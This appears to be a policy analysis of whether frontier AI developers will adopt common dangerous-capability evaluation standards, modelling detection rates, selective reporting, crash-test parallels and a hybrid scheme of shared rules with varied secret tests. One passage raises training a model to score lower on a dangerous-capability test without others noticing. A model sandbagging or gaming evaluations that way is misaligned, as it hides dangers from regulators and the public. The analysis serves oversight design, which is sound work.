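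The closest published forecast is about outside testing: sandman (2025) asked users of a public forecasting site *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*. Their combined forecast rose from 51% in June 2025, as shown on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), to 75% by 5 June 2026. The forecasts for government control in Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory* also rose during part of that period.

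| Event | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 60% | 75% |
| The US adopts mandatory safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| The US government gains a veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028 | 10% | 30% |
| Catastrophic-risk evaluation by accredited bodies becomes mandatory in the US before 2035 | – | 45% |

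Forecasters can expect both more regulation and more untested releases without contradiction, because a single untested model anywhere in the world settles the 2029 question. If developers release ten frontier models that year and each has a 13% chance of skipping outside tests, the chance that at least one does so is about 75%, even though 87% of models would be tested on average. The question doesn't cover whether outside evaluators use the same tests, so it is only a rough guide to standardisation. The June forecast also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the White House Accord.

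Forecasters give much lower odds to outcomes that require every developer to act. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* showed an 11% chance that all of them will be collaborating on safety research at the start of 2030.

The next table gives rough estimates of the chance that the leading American developers will all follow the same written rule by the end of 2028. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has published forecasts to check them against.

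| Part of the standard | Rough chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 50% | It rarely delays a release, and some laws already require parts of it |
| Outside checking | 40% | Companies have promised to hire auditors but have not agreed what auditors should check |
| Scoring | 30% | Shared guidance covers simple tests better than tests of dangerous abilities |
| Test timing | 25% | Companies test at different points, though a law could set dates |
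| Thresholds | 10% | A common threshold could hold back a particular company's model |

The 40% figure is the chance that auditors at every company check the same things to the same depth. Some kind of outside checking is much more likely. The Accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the Accord binding.

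Common scoring depends on methods that do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, in which some duties, such as comparable reports and outside audits, can work only after others are in place. Evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring cyber abilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, or loss of control, and OpenAI's plan would leave CAISI to develop these methods with the companies it measures. Even for privacy, which has a longer regulatory history, Spivack and Rosenberger note in *What Gets Measured Gets Governed* that there are several AI benchmarks but no broadly accepted standard across the industry.

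Thresholds are the least likely part to be standardised, although OpenAI has proposed some. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI measured these values on its own private code, so other developers can't repeat the test. Reportedly, no other developer had agreed to the proposal.

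The chance that developers adopt all five parts can't be higher than the chance that they adopt thresholds, so it is at most 10%. It would be lower if the standard also had to cover Chinese developers. Industry opposition has already delayed one plan. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays reporting by The Information that the White House's draft order for a joint public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected.

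### How missing standards weaken detection

Without common test conditions, nobody can reliably combine developers' results into one trend. If one developer tests with AISI's small token budget for cyber tasks and a rival later uses the large one, an equally capable model could appear seven times better. At a doubling time of four months, that difference would look like 11 months of progress. If the budgets were the other way round, the same difference could hide 11 months of real progress.

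Comparable results would also reveal a change in the pace of progress sooner. If ability grows steadily and scores scatter evenly around the trend, the time needed to measure the growth rate to a given precision is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of results per year. If five developers release models equally often and improve at the same rate, they could pool their results and measure that rate in about seven months as precisely as one of them could alone in a year.

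A developer that chooses its own tests can report only the most favourable result. Suppose it has three tests that fail independently, each of which detects a dangerous ability in 80% of the models that have it. If the developer raises the alert when any test detects the ability, it catches 99% of these models. If it reports only the most reassuring result, it raises the alert only when all three tests detect the ability, and it catches 51%. Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty if the team checks worrying results more closely than reassuring ones. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in November, so outsiders may never learn about a test that a company ran and left out.

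Attackers can choose between models, so the developer with the weakest tests largely determines how big the gap is. If four developers detect a danger and add safeguards, an attacker can use the fifth developer's model. The problem is worse if the fifth developer has let people download its model, because it can't recall the copies once it discovers the danger. The planned Standards Authority may leave this gap open at first because, according to 李, its organisers expect Meta and many developers of open models to be outside the first round of assessments, though the rules could apply to them later if their models become capable enough.

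Finally, an alert at one company need not lead to action at another. METR notes that even California's SB 53 binds each developer only to its own framework. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

Without a shared standard, developers can waste useful warning from each other's results. Suppose a rival is three months behind the developer in the break-in case. When the developer's model reaches the alert threshold, the rival could learn that its own model will probably reach it in about three months, even if its own tests are poor. OpenAI's public announcement about GPT-6 Astra in August gave its competitors this kind of warning, but no shared rule required them to test their own models more closely.

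### Five developers and one standard

An invented example shows how much a common test could improve detection. Suppose that five developers are equally likely to build the first model that can complete a forty-hour intrusion, and that their tests for this ability have sensitivities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Nobody knows the sensitivities of the real tests, because measuring them would require models already known to have the ability.

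If developer i builds the first dangerous model with probability wᵢ, and its test has sensitivity sᵢ, the chance of detection is

Σ wᵢ × sᵢ.

With equal chances, this is the average of the five sensitivities, 0.66. If all five developers adopted a common test with a sensitivity of 0.9, detection would rise to 0.9. But if adoption has only a 20% chance, the expected figure is

0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.708,

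or about 0.71. The low chance of adoption removes four-fifths of the possible gain.

A more modest rule could do better. If the two developers with the weakest tests improved them to 0.7 and the others changed nothing, detection would rise to 0.78, half the gain from the excellent common test. The modest rule is the better choice if its chance of adoption is above 40%, which is plausible because the three developers with better tests would not have to change anything.

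Detection also depends on which developers adopt the standard. If only the two strongest adopt it, detection stays at 0.66, because their tests already meet it. This could easily happen with a voluntary standard, since adopting it requires the least extra work from developers that already meet it.

Assuming that every developer is equally likely to build the dangerous model first is a simplification. If the two best testers each have a 35% chance of being first, and the others have chances of 15%, 10% and 5%, the probability of detection without a standard is 0.80. If the order is reversed, so that the weakest testers are most likely to be first, it is 0.52. A common standard would therefore help much more if a developer with poor tests might build the model first.

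All five developers may also build such a model eventually. If their tests fail independently, the chance that every developer detects the danger in its own model is 8.5%.

### When a common test makes detection worse

The common test might have a sensitivity of only 0.5. If developers used it in place of their own tests, the two best developers would give up much better ones. They might do this if a law treated the common test as sufficient. If the common test were only a minimum, they would keep their own tests, and even a poor standard would help a little.

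| Common rule | Detection if all five adopt it | Expected detection with a 20% chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| A good test (0.9) replaces the developers' own | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A poor test (0.5) replaces the developers' own | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| A poor test (0.5) is the minimum | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Standard-setters may not know in advance whether their test is good or poor. If both are equally likely and the test replaces the developers' own, detection after adoption averages 0.70, barely better than with no standard. If the test is only a minimum, the average is 0.80. Standard-setters who doubt their test should therefore make it a minimum.

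A common test can also give every developer the same blind spot. For example, The Vanguard USA reports that Pachocki, who proposes measuring perplexity, acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Developers who relied on perplexity alone would all miss abilities gained this way, which is presumably one reason he wants to combine it with other measurements.

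Testing each model in two different ways reduces this risk. If two tests each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and fail independently, the chance that at least one of them detects the danger is

1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91.

If two tests each detect 70% of risky models but always miss the same ones, together they still detect only 70%. Most real pairs probably fall between this complete overlap and full independence, because evaluators often use similar tasks and tools. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the two tests would detect about 80%.

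Even if companies use different tests, each model may still get only one. Suppose each of the five developers builds a dangerous model, and every test has a sensitivity of 0.7. The table compares giving each model a different test, where the tests fail independently, with giving all five models a common test that returns the same result for each.

| Outcome | Five independent tests | One common test |
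|---|---|---|
| At least one developer detects the danger | 99.8% | 70% |
| At least one developer misses the danger | 83% | 30% |

Independent tests are much better than a common test if one alert makes every developer look harder, because somebody will almost certainly raise an alert. If each developer responds only to its own alert, the common test is better because it is less likely to leave a dangerous model undetected. Developers today mostly use varied tests without shared triggers, so they get little of the benefit of variety.

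Developers may also train to a test once they know it, even if they never see the exact questions. The challenges that Schuett and colleagues put to experts included Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training can lower a score as well as raise it. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, asked researchers to study how easily someone could train a model to do worse on a particular dangerous-capability test without others noticing. A common test would be the obvious target, because one such effort would lower the score that every regulator uses.

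Suppose training to the common test removes a tenth of its remaining sensitivity every six months. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would fall to 0.81, then 0.73, then 0.66. After 18 months, the five developers would be no better off than if they had kept their original mixture of tests and nobody had trained to those.

Fixing rules too early is also risky, because a token cap that was reasonable in early 2025 would have been far too low a year later. Paskov and colleagues therefore propose a permanent group of independent researchers to keep European evaluation standards up to date. The group would need the power to replace a test quickly, since it could take months to discover that a popular one no longer works.

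### Crash tests for cars

Car safety has relied on common tests for decades. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a summary of a panel discussion, mentions two possible models for AI: AS9100, a quality-management standard for aerospace companies, and the star ratings that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gives to cars. Star ratings are the closer parallel because they depend on crashing the product itself, whereas AS9100 covers how a company operates.

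Standardised crash tests can reflect the risk of death in real crashes. In 1995, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began a test in which part of a car's front hits a barrier. It later found that drivers of cars rated "good" on this test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the cars or their drivers.

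By 2012, the existing frontal tests were saturated because nearly every new car did well in them. The institute added a test in which only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Only three of the first eleven cars it tested earned a "good" or "acceptable" rating. Manufacturers then improved their designs, and in 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with "good" driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned "good" on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had strengthened the tested side more than the other.

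Car safety testing supports both sides of the argument about standardising AI evaluations. Common tests let buyers compare cars and gave manufacturers a reason to improve them, but manufacturers improved what they expected the institute to measure. The institute found the remaining weakness by changing the test while still rating every car the same way.

The comparison with car crash tests fails in two respects. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, so researchers can check whether crash test results predict deaths. Catastrophic misuse of AI is too rare for a similar check, and nobody should wait for enough cases to make one possible. Crash testers can also buy a car from a dealer, while evaluators need the developer's permission to test an AI model before release.

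AI evaluations also have to keep up with faster change than crash tests do. The institute introduced its tougher frontal test seventeen years after its first, and the physics of a crash stayed the same in that time. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Crash ratings also describe how well a car protects people now, so they do not need to give anyone time to prepare for future dangers.

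### Common rules with varied tests

A compromise would standardise reporting, scoring and the response to an alert, but keep the tests varied and partly secret. Each developer would run its own test and a second one held by an outside body, and would use the same scoring rules for both. In the break-in case, the developer would keep its fifty practice intrusions, and the outside body would add a set that the developer had never seen.

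If the outside test in the five-developer example has a sensitivity of 0.7 and fails independently of the developers' own tests, detection at the weakest developer rises from 0.3 to 0.79, and average detection across all five rises from 0.66 to 0.90. This average matches that of the excellent common test, although the outside test is much less sensitive. The gain is smaller if the two tests tend to fail on the same models. In the worst case, the less sensitive test catches nothing that the other misses, and average detection is 0.78. The outside body should therefore design its tasks without copying the developers' methods.

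Two tests also produce more false alarms than one. If each test flags 5% of harmless models, the pair flags nearly 10%. This higher rate is acceptable if an alert leads only to closer study, but it would cause needless delays if every alert stopped training.

Varied tests need a common technical format. Paskov and colleagues use "portability" to mean that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on different computer systems. Their examples include METR's Task Standard and the UK institute's evaluation software, Inspect. With a shared format, the outside body could send a new test to five developers without each rebuilding it, and could replace the test when it became saturated.

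Using different tests makes scores harder to compare and trends harder to measure. Evaluators could include some of the same secret tasks in every test, as exam boards do when they compare papers from different years. If models solve 50% of the shared tasks in both tests, but 30% of the remaining tasks in the first and 45% in the second, the first test is probably harder. Ten shared tasks are too few to rank two models, but results from many models could show how much to adjust the scores.

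Evaluators can also check for training to the test by comparing a model's scores on public and private tasks, as Open Philanthropy recommends.

Developers could agree on a shared trigger without a shared threshold, which is the part they are least likely to accept. When one developer raised its own alert, it would tell the others and the relevant government institutes, and each of the others would run the secret test on its newest model within two weeks. The company raising the alert would have to reveal only which danger it concerned. Most of the experts in the thresholds survey already supported a similar disclosure. Companies could still set their thresholds too high, but they would have to test when a more cautious rival raised an alert.

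False alarms would also spread between companies. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of raising a false alert each quarter, the chance that at least one does so is 23%, and all five would then have to run the test. A large company can afford an extra round of automated tests, but a rule that made all five stop training would be abandoned after a few false alarms.

If a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could read secret test tasks from its records, so evaluators would have to run the test elsewhere or treat the tasks as exposed after use. At least one other qualified group should also check the tasks for faults. Both requirements take skilled people, and the outside body may not have enough staff to test every model.

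The body should then start with the developers whose own tests are weakest. In the example, two independent outside tests would raise average detection to 0.83 if the body used them on the two developers with the weakest tests, and to 0.69 if it used them on the two with the strongest. The developers with the weakest tests may also be the least willing to volunteer, so a government that wants most of the benefit may have to require outside tests by law.
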